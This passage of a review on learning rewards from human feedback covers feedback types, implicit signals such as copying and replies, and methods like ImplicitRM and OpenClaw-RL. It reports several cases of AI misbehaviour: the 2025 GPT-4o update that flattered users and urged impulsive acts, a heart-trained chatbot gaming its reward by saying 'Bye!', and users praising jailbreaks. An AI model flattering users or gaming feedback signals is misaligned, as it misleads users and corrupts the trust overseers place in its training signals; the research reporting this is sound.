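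Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes this model is sure to find the right policies only if the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one for her goal, and actions tied for best are also tied for most frequent. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour loses this guarantee if the person's behaviour departs from that assumption in any way.

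Teaching can break this condition. A teacher who is free to use the grass takes it 75% of the time, although both paths are equally good for her. After enough walks, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would conclude that she values the grass path 1.1 points more than the pavement. This error does no harm while the paths are equally long, but if the pavement were shorter, the learner might choose the longer grass path for her.

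*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also measures how large the errors can be. On its scale, two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way, and no distance exceeds 1. Skalse and Abate proved that if people's behaviour can differ even slightly from the Boltzmann model, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 1 from the true reward function. If the learner is slightly wrong about how much people discount later rewards, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. However, being wrong about β doesn't change the ranking of policies.

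A small change in behavior can cause such an extreme error. Someone who values the grass path 0.02 points more than the pavement takes the grass path 50.5% of the time when β is 1. If an unrelated habit lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers the opposite preference. The distance is then 1 because it doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, but she would hardly notice the mistake. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical errors are this bad.

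Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They agree that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause enormous errors, but prove that under further assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Improving the model would then reliably make the inferred reward more accurate. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits the data best, fails in most real cases.

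### Can a learner adjust to the person?

A designer wouldn't need to fix an assumption in advance if the learner could work out how each person communicates. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this in a block-building game with two speakers. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks" after a request for green ones. One speaker left out a detail only when it was the same as before. With the other speaker, assuming the missing detail was unchanged led to the wrong structure in 8 of 12 cases.

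Bila and colleagues call the unreliable speaker literal because only her explicit words can be trusted. She is still giving instructions, so she isn't literal in the sense of merely pursuing her own goal. But the model, in a similar way to the learner watching the walker, has to determine how much to infer from what someone didn't do.

A correct structure earned the model 10 points, a wrong one lost it 10, and asking a question lost it 5. The model therefore had no reason to ask the reliable speaker questions. With the literal speaker, assuming that the missing detail was the same as before would lose an average of 3.3 points per incomplete instruction, while asking first and then building correctly would earn 5. The table compares what the three models did with the best strategy for a model that already knows the speakers.

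| | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the literal speaker | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. But when Bila and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 in a separate version of the game, all three gave lower ratings for incomplete instructions from the literal speaker, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1, whose ratings changed most with the speaker, asked almost no questions.

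The models had only 20 instructions from each speaker, and developers have released stronger ones since. But people adjusted in an equally short game. Half of the human participants asked at least one question. Those who did asked on 37% of trials with the literal speaker and 28% with the reliable one, even though nobody answered them.

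## Which kind of feedback conveys the most?

Learners often misjudge what people mean, so it also matters whether a designer asks for ratings, instructions or descriptions. The most useful kind of feedback depends on what the learner will do next, which features the learner and the person share, and how reliably the person can give each kind.

### Advice for mushroom pickers

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions in a game about picking mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures, and each mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth 3 points and a striped blue one −3.

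A tourist visits a patch with three different kinds and picks one. A guide who knows the values can see this patch and gives one piece of advice. The tourist may then visit other patches alone, which neither of them has seen. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect the next situation, so the tourist has to learn values but not plan ahead.

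An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. The tourist takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, and the tourist then tends to pick whatever has the highest expected value, treating every other feature as worth 0 on average. The value of advice u in the present patch s is:

U_now(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a)

Here π(a | u, s) is the probability that the tourist picks mushroom a after hearing the advice, and R(a) is what that mushroom is worth. U_later is the average of the same quantity over all 84 possible patches. If the tourist will visit H patches in total, the advice is worth, per patch:

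U(u) = (1/H) · U_now(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_later(u)

Sumers and colleagues call H the horizon and use it to measure autonomy. When H = 1, the guide supervises the tourist's only decision, and when H is large, the tourist mostly acts alone.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The table applies the game's rules to three pieces of advice, with the best in each row in bold.

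| Patches to visit | "Take the spotted red one" | "Blue is −2" | "Green is +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | **0.73** | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.84 | **0.87** |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.91 | **1.12** |

The instruction leads the tourist to the best mushroom in the first patch. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and the tourist has to guess in the rest, so the instruction is worth only 0.25 per later patch. "Blue is −2" leaves the tourist to guess between the two red mushrooms in the first patch but prevents the worst mistakes later. "Green is +2" doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the most useful thing to know in later patches.

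If the guide instead rates the solid blue mushroom −2 after the tourist has picked it, the tourist can't tell how much of the −2 comes from the colour and how much from the texture. By the same rules, this rating is worth about 0.75 per later patch, which is more than the instruction's 0.25 but less than the 0.96 from "blue is −2". The tourist also has to make a bad pick to get the rating.

When Sumers and colleagues simulated guides in all 84 starting patches, instructions were best at H = 1 and descriptions overtook them as the horizon grew. With only three mushrooms to choose from, descriptions did nearly as well even at H = 1, because naming one feature often singled out the best mushroom. Instructions have more of an advantage in larger patches because they can always single out the best mushroom.

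### What human guides chose

The researchers then asked people to be the guides. After screening, 99 online participants each advised 28 tourists, who had zero, one or three further patches to visit. Participants picked an instruction or a description from drop-down menus and never saw what the tourists did with it. Nearly everyone used both. They favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more, as the model predicts.

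A learner can use this pattern in reverse. If it hears "take the spotted red one", the guide was probably thinking only of this patch, so it should infer little beyond a preference among these three mushrooms. If it hears "spotted is +1", the guide probably had later patches in mind, and the features left unmentioned probably matter less. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that infers the horizon and the reward function together:

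P(r | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | r, s, H) · P(H) · P(r)

The sum runs over possible horizons, and P(u | r, s, H) is the probability that a guide with horizon H would choose this advice. They compared it with learners that assumed a fixed horizon, one that was told the true horizon, and one that read the advice literally, without reasoning about the guide. The last column shows how far each learner fell short of the best possible total when it then learned from 25 picks of its own.

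| How the learner interprets the advice | Reward per later patch | Shortfall after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| At face value | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A learner that knew every value would earn 1.75 per patch. The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that knew it, which should be impossible if people followed the model exactly. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that some misspecification is inevitable. The learner that knew the horizon still did better in the longer test.

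Inferring the horizon helped only with instructions. Compared with taking the words at face value, it raised the reward by 0.42 per patch after an instruction and lowered it by 0.07 after a description. The gain after instructions is large partly because a learner that takes the words at face value gets nothing from an instruction once the named mushroom is out of sight.

The loss on descriptions comes from the model's wrong assumption that guides care only about the tourist's reward and will exaggerate when that helps. In the example above with two patches, the false claim "spotted is +2" would earn 0.81 per patch, more than any true advice. A learner that expects such claims can't fully trust the stated number. But the human guides almost always gave the true value. A learner that reasoned about instructions and took descriptions at face value would have earned about 0.98.

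These guides had been taught the value of every feature and could look it up at any time. An owner who winces at the state of her table may know which cloth she wants but be unable to name the feature that bothers her. In that case, she may only be able to give an instruction.

### Telling and showing

A demonstration also leaves the learner to work out which features mattered, and this gets harder as the rule gets more complicated. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested 208 pairs of people in a collecting game. Objects differed in colour, shape and fill, and each was worth 1 or −1. The teacher knew the values and, after each of the learner's attempts, either sent a chat message or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten levels, the learner judged all eight kinds of object.

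The simplest rule depended on one feature, such as colour. Under the middle one, filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good and the rest were bad. The hardest involved all three features. Language helped more as the rules got harder. The researchers' regression implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the middle one and 3.6 for the hardest. People who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, though the evidence for this was weaker.

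A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could see only where the good objects were. Those who taught by chat had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help on the next level. Their learners scored worse than those taught by demonstration, even with the simplest rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before.

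So a description works well only if the teacher and the learner have the same features available. In this experiment the teacher lacked features that the learner had. The reverse happens when a teacher can recognise oiled wood but the robot can't.

Three quarters of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the most points possible on their level. The demonstrators had been asked to teach, and most did the task well, as a literal learner would predict. They may still have been trying to teach, since collecting the good objects is also a sensible way to show which ones are good. Learners found the game hard, even though their teachers had found it easy to demonstrate.

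Teachers using precise language can still omit useful information. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study with a similar title, many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects, such as pink circles, but mentioned late or never that triangles were worthless. Shared human conventions can't fully explain the advantage of language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that artificial agents that had to invent their own signals also taught harder tasks better with language than with demonstrations, and that language was more robust to incompetent teachers.

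### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In the widest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback, then trained a policy on each reward model. A program, not people, generated 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback from the true reward function and expert policies. The ten simulated environments were six movement tasks (running, walking, hopping or swimming), one task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into place, and three driving tasks.

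| Kind of feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more reward |
| Demonstration | The best expert's behaviour from a given starting point |
| Correction | An expert clip paired with the worse clip it improves on |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
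| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher average |

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which are the standard choice for language models. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts'. In others, including swimming and the four-legged "ant", every kind produced much worse policies than training on the true reward did.

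The researchers then added noise to the feedback. They shifted the numbers in ratings and descriptions, flipped comparisons (most often the closest ones), and disturbed the recorded situations and actions in demonstrations. Descriptions were the most robust, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward function. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to pairs that were almost equally good.

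Part of the descriptions' advantage came from the experiment's setup. Each description gave the learner a number for a single step, while each comparison gave it one choice between clips of up to 50 steps, so the learner had to work out which steps mattered. The result shows how useful such descriptions would be, but people might give far fewer and far worse ones.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward function was also a poor predictor of the policy's quality. The simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward model that correlated only weakly with the true one, while the ant did badly with one that correlated strongly.

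Metz and colleagues combined the kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of all six reward models, either equally or with more weight on the more confident models. This matched the best single kind in one running task but did no better than the average single kind in a walking task. In preliminary trials, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone, so a designer may gain more by choosing a good pair than by using every kind available.

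None of this can test the effect of intent, because the simulated feedback contains no teaching strategy for a pedagogic learner to interpret. The program scored each clip on its reward alone, without accounting for what the reward model had already learned. The experts never repeated a useful movement or took a detour to teach, as people did on the grid of coloured tiles.

The same limit applies to most of the results in *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), which tested hints such as "more to the left". The learner already had a reward function and used the hints to decide what to try, so these results measure how much hints help exploration, not what they reveal about the person's goals. In a billiards game, programs that gave hints needed only a fifth as many labels as programs that gave plain scores to speed up learning by the same amount. When a four-legged robot had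 to find its way to a goal, they needed almost a tenth as many. Demonstrations needed even fewer labels in the robot task, 50 to 100 against 350 to 500 for hints, but were no more efficient than hints in billiards.

### How reliably people give each kind

Even a very informative kind of feedback is of little use if people often make mistakes when giving it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore argue that a learner should fit the rationality coefficient β separately for each kind of feedback. They ask a person to pursue a known reward function, collect a few demonstrations, comparisons or stops, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. The learner then uses these β values to infer an unknown reward function.

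In their simulations, setting β too high did much more harm than setting it too low. Suppose one of two cleaning orders is worth 1 point more to an owner, and her β is 0.5, so she picks the better one 62% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 will be 99% sure after one answer, but wrong 38% of the time. If her β is 5 and the robot assumes 0.5, it will be only 62% sure after one answer, even though her answers are right 99% of the time. Ten consistent answers will bring it to 99%.

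The most informative kind of feedback also changed with β, even when people were equally reliable at every kind. Demonstrations were most informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible option, including many that reveal nothing, while a well-chosen comparison leaves those out.

For example, a robot's owner has a cupboard of sixteen cleaning products. The robot knows that twelve are worth 0 points to her. One of the other four is worth 1 point and the rest are worth 0, but the robot doesn't know which one is valuable. It can watch her choose from the whole cupboard, or ask her to choose between two of the four.

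| | Robot then identifies the right product, β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses from all sixteen | 32% | 93% |
| She chooses between two of the four | 37% | 50% |

Without any feedback, the robot would be right 25% of the time. A reliable owner tells it far more by choosing freely than by answering a narrower question. An erratic owner who chooses freely mostly picks something irrelevant, so the narrower question works slightly better. This is a reason to doubt the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons regardless of who the user is.

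Fitting β also improved the inferences for some simulated people whose biases the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. It helped when they were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic. In a study with seven real users, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give, while comparisons were easy. Fitted values improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because the fitted values led it not to rely on the demonstrations.

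However, β counts every departure from the most rewarding behaviour as a mistake. Someone who takes a detour to show the robot a second cupboard would get a low β for demonstrations, and the robot would then discount the detour she meant as a lesson. A low fitted β could mean that a person is clumsy or that she is teaching, and the robot should give her demonstrations less weight in the first case and more in the second.

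### Scores and written critiques

Language models can take in much richer feedback than a rating, but standard training gives them very little information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a right-or-wrong reward or a preference label carries a single bit per answer, while full demonstrations carry far more but are expensive to write. They propose critiques as a middle option, since users, annotators and automated judges already produce them in large numbers.

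In their setup, the model answers, receives a critique and answers again. It won't have a critique when people use it, so training has to make the first answer better. One method trains the model to produce its improved second answer on the first try. The other trains it to predict the critique as well, so that it learns what a critic would object to.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes a similar case for training directly on verbal feedback. Most real feedback is mixed, such as praise for an answer's accuracy and a complaint about its length, and a single score doesn't show what was praised and what was criticized. Scores are also hard to keep on the same scale across mathematics, programming and games.

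Written feedback can help even when the learner ultimately needs a number. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares two reward models trained on the same amount of data to imitate a stronger "expert" model. One learned from the expert's full written feedback and the other only from its scores. In every round of training, a policy trained against the score-only model began to exploit that model's flaws within 200 steps. The model trained on full feedback was significantly more robust.

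The same work found that training against reward models that agreed more closely with the expert generally gave better results, whereas Metz and colleagues found little connection between agreement and results in their simulated robots. The expert was a language model giving feedback on request, so the experiment measures how much of a critique a score leaves out under favourable conditions. People who criticise a chatbot while doing their own work may leave out much of what an expert grader would write.

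## Reading the behaviour of language-model users

Most people who open a chatbot want an email, a recipe or a working program. Their behaviour along the way is evidence of what they like, and developers can record it at almost no cost. But a single conversation may contain work, thanks, complaints and an occasional attempt to teach, and developers can rarely tell from the log which of these a given message is.

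Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. The table lists five things she might do with the result.

| What she does | Her most likely purpose | How a learner could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it a thumbs-up | To express pleasure, or to tell the developer that it's good | She may like the sympathy in it more than the email |
| Copies it | To send it | She may plan to rewrite most of it first |
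| Asks again in other words | To get a better email | She may want two versions to choose from |
| Writes "mention the date it broke" | To get this email fixed | She may not want dates in her other emails |
| Leaves | To get on with her day | She may be satisfied, fed up or on the phone |

When a user copies the chatbot's text because she needs it, the copying is literal feedback. Her correction has the form of an instruction, but she is trying to fix one email, not train a future model.

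The thumbs-up is harder to classify. It is explicit, because the button exists only for feedback, and under the classification in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues it would be evaluative and therefore pedagogic. But the user may press it just to express approval, without meaning to teach the model. A learner that treated her as a teacher would also infer that the answers she didn't mark were probably worse, since it would expect a teacher to mark the good ones.

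### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chat models trained partly to earn "love" reactions, which are hearts that users attach to a message. The original model included "bye" in 0.72% of its messages. The share rose to 2% in a version trained moderately on hearts and 2.8% in one trained heavily. In some conversations, the heavily trained model repeatedly answered gibberish with "Bye!"

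This happened because users generally gave hearts as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The users had presumably enjoyed the conversation, not the farewell. In the notation of Metz and colleagues, the learner had the right value but attached it to the wrong target. Collecting more hearts wouldn't solve the problem, because farewells do receive more of them. The paper suggests optimizing for hearts only while a separate helpfulness score stays high.

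Pleasure can also be a poor guide even when the feedback has the right target. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could leave users less in control of their own beliefs or decisions. Users gave these conversations favourable thumbs ratings, at least in the short term. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so they don't prove that people prefer to lose control. But a reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour such conversations.

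### Thumbs data in the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began rolling it back four days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy of an updated model, but were not the only cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on these ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

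A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 0.2 on the primary signal and loses by 0.3 on thumbs. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training favours honesty only when:

0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.3 × w

This requires w to be below 0.4. At 0.35 the model learns to be honest, and at 0.45 it learns to flatter. The numbers are invented, but any two conflicting signals have a threshold like this.

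OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, comparing versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users liked the update, but the test had the same weakness as the training, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

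A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. It attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what users want from a chatbot, but it is harder to learn from. If a user is still satisfied after three months, the learner has to work out which of several hundred replies were responsible.

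### Copying needs an occasion

Far more people use an answer than rate it, so developers would like to learn from actions such as copying. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and has a reason to copy it. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru can be happy with the answer without copying it.

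Suppose users like 60 of 100 answers, and have an occasion to copy one answer in ten, whether or not they like it.

| | Occasion to copy | No occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 6 (copied) | 54 |
| Disliked | 4 | 36 |

The log shows 6 copies and 94 answers that nobody copied. A learner that treats all 94 as disliked mislabels 54 of them.

The error would matter less if it were the same for every kind of answer, because the learner could still rank the answers. But people have more occasion to copy some kinds than others. Suppose they like 40 of 100 factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, and they like 80 of 100 replies in casual conversation but copy only one in forty of those. The log then has 20 copies of factual answers and 2 of conversational replies, so the factual answers look ten times as good to the learner, although people liked half as many of them.

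The correction that Wang and colleagues propose, ImplicitRM, uses two small neural networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability p that the user liked an answer, and the other estimates the probability t that she would act on it if she did. Training repeats three steps:

1. If she copied the answer, count it as liked, with an occasion to copy.
2. If she didn't, use p and t to divide the answer among the other three cells of the table. The share for "liked, but no occasion" is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).
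3. Adjust both networks to fit these shares.

With p at 0.6 and t at 0.1, the share in step 2 is 0.54 / 0.94, or 57%. The first network learns from each uncopied answer as if it were 57% liked and 43% disliked. Over all 94 uncopied answers, the liked shares add up to the missing 54.

The researchers tested this on three sets of answers that people or AI models had already rated. They hid most of the positive ratings to imitate users who like an answer but don't copy it, then measured how well each reward model recovered the ratings. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

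| Dataset | Uncopied means disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, and the best competing methods also avoid doing this. On UltraFeedback, the advantage over the simple method shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked answers that led to an action rose from 10% to 90%. The better reward models also produced safer chatbots, as judged by another language model.

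The copy rate alone can't separate a user's chance of liking an answer from their chance of copying it if they do, and simulated copies can't fully expose this weakness in the method. A copy rate of 6% fits a 60% chance of liking and a 10% chance of acting, but it fits 10% and 60% equally well, because the rate depends only on the product. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the shares in step 2 are already correct, so it doesn't settle which split is right. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly showed that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they act on it. A developer could find the right split by asking a small sample of users whether they liked answers they hadn't copied.

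ImplicitRM also assumes that users approve of every answer they copy. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception. People also copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is, or copy faulty code to see what error it gives.

### What people type next

A user's reply to a model's answer carries more detail than the act of copying that answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS users were mostly comparing chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs and mostly used it for everyday tasks.

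The researchers read about 110 conversations and marked every message that contained feedback, excluding the first message in each conversation. Feedback could be praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with or without a correction, or a request for something missing, such as labels on a graph.

| Messages with feedback | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| User's second message | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
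| Fifth message or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Feedback is therefore very common in long conversations, which makes sense because people who get what they want have little reason to keep typing. The LMSYS figures are probably too high for chats in general, because the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Most of the feedback was negative. Nearly all feedback served the user's immediate task. For example, a request to label the y-axis is a way to get a better graph.

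Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In a larger sample sorted by a language model, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for answering requests that it should have refused. In LMSYS, many were trying to "jailbreak" it (get round its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it to continue. These users did intend to influence the model's behaviour, but only for the next few minutes, and a developer wouldn't want to make that influence permanent.

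The researchers then tested whether the content of negative feedback could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations from each source in which the user was dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests. They gave it only the request in one version, and added the first answer and the user's complaint in the other. They trained two small models on the new answers and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

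| Logs and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely.

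Another of their results supports this. A reward model compared two new answers to each LMSYS request, one written with the user's feedback and one without. The answer written with feedback won 19% of the time when the model scored both against the original request alone, and 48% when it was also given the feedback. Much of what users added was specific to them. If one user follows "plot my sales" with "make it a pie chart", a model that learns to answer "plot my sales" with a pie chart is applying her instruction to everyone.

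Simply encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones worked no better. With LMSYS data, this left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

### Self-distillation from a follow-up message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use replies without asking a stronger model for new answers. They start from the observation that a chatbot can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Their method trains it to behave that way before the complaint:

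1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The same model receives the request again, this time with the reply attached as a hint about what the user will say next.
3. For each token (a word or part of a word) in its original answer, the method compares the token's probability with and without the hint.
4. Training makes a token more likely in future if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

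The size of each change depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A = log [P(token | request, reply) / P(token | request)]

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user complains. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 90% to 95% and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 60% to 6%. Then A is +0.05 for "YES" and −2.3 for the comma, so training barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes the model less likely to continue after it. The update has the same form as COACH's, with A in place of a person's rating.

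An unrelated reply has little effect. When a user asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the second request barely changes the probability of any word in the email, so A stays close to zero. The method therefore needs no rule for deciding which messages count as feedback. It uses the model's interpretation of the reply, including any mistakes.

For the main test, the researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The last column uses 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random.

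| Test | Before | After, selected logs | After, random logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, but they come from ordinary conversations without ratings. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when the model can reliably interpret a user's reply. The answers in the logs came from older GPT models. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying them.

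The method can also adapt a model to one person, in which case a preference for pie charts is worth learning. In the tests, language models played the users, and one simulated user liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed, the adapted model's summaries changed to match. But the same language model played the user and judged the summaries, and it had a fixed preference to express, whereas a real person may want a casual summary one day and a formal one for her boss the next.

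### A score for every reply and a hint for some

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a reply into evaluative and instructive parts, much as Sumers and colleagues separated sentiment from features. The system trains OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, while people use it.

1. After each reply, a judge model votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority gives the score.
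2. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't. "You should have checked the file first" does, so the judge rewrites it as a short hint.
3. If there is a hint, the system adds it to the original request and compares the agent's word probabilities with and without it, as in self-distillation.
4. One update combines the score, which applies to the whole response, with the hint, which applies word by word.

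The judge may write several candidate hints. The system picks the one that changes the agent's most likely next words the least, because a vague or irrelevant hint can pull training in a strange direction. It also limits how far any single word can shift.

Qwen3-32B simulated all the users in the personal-agent tests. It played a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The simulated users never revealed their preference in their first message. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response satisfied the preference three times in a row. They compared the system with Mem0 and Cognee, two tools that give the agent a memory instead of retraining it.

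| Method | Sessions, three users share a model | Sessions, one model each |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly beat using either alone, because hints carry more information but scores are available far more often. With one model per user, however, the system was no faster than a memory, which is simpler and can be inspected or deleted by the user. The system had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. They used it for different jobs, so the model could use the task to determine which preference applied.

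The simulated users were also unusually helpful. The student asked for a revision whenever the homework looked AI-written. A real student might fix the formatting by hand or give up, and the agent would then get no reply to learn from.

### What a purchase reveals

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (August 2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, worked with logs of real customers using Jingyan, an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They call purchases explicit feedback, but in the terms of Kaufmann and colleagues a purchase is implicit and literal, because customers buy products to have them, not to give feedback.

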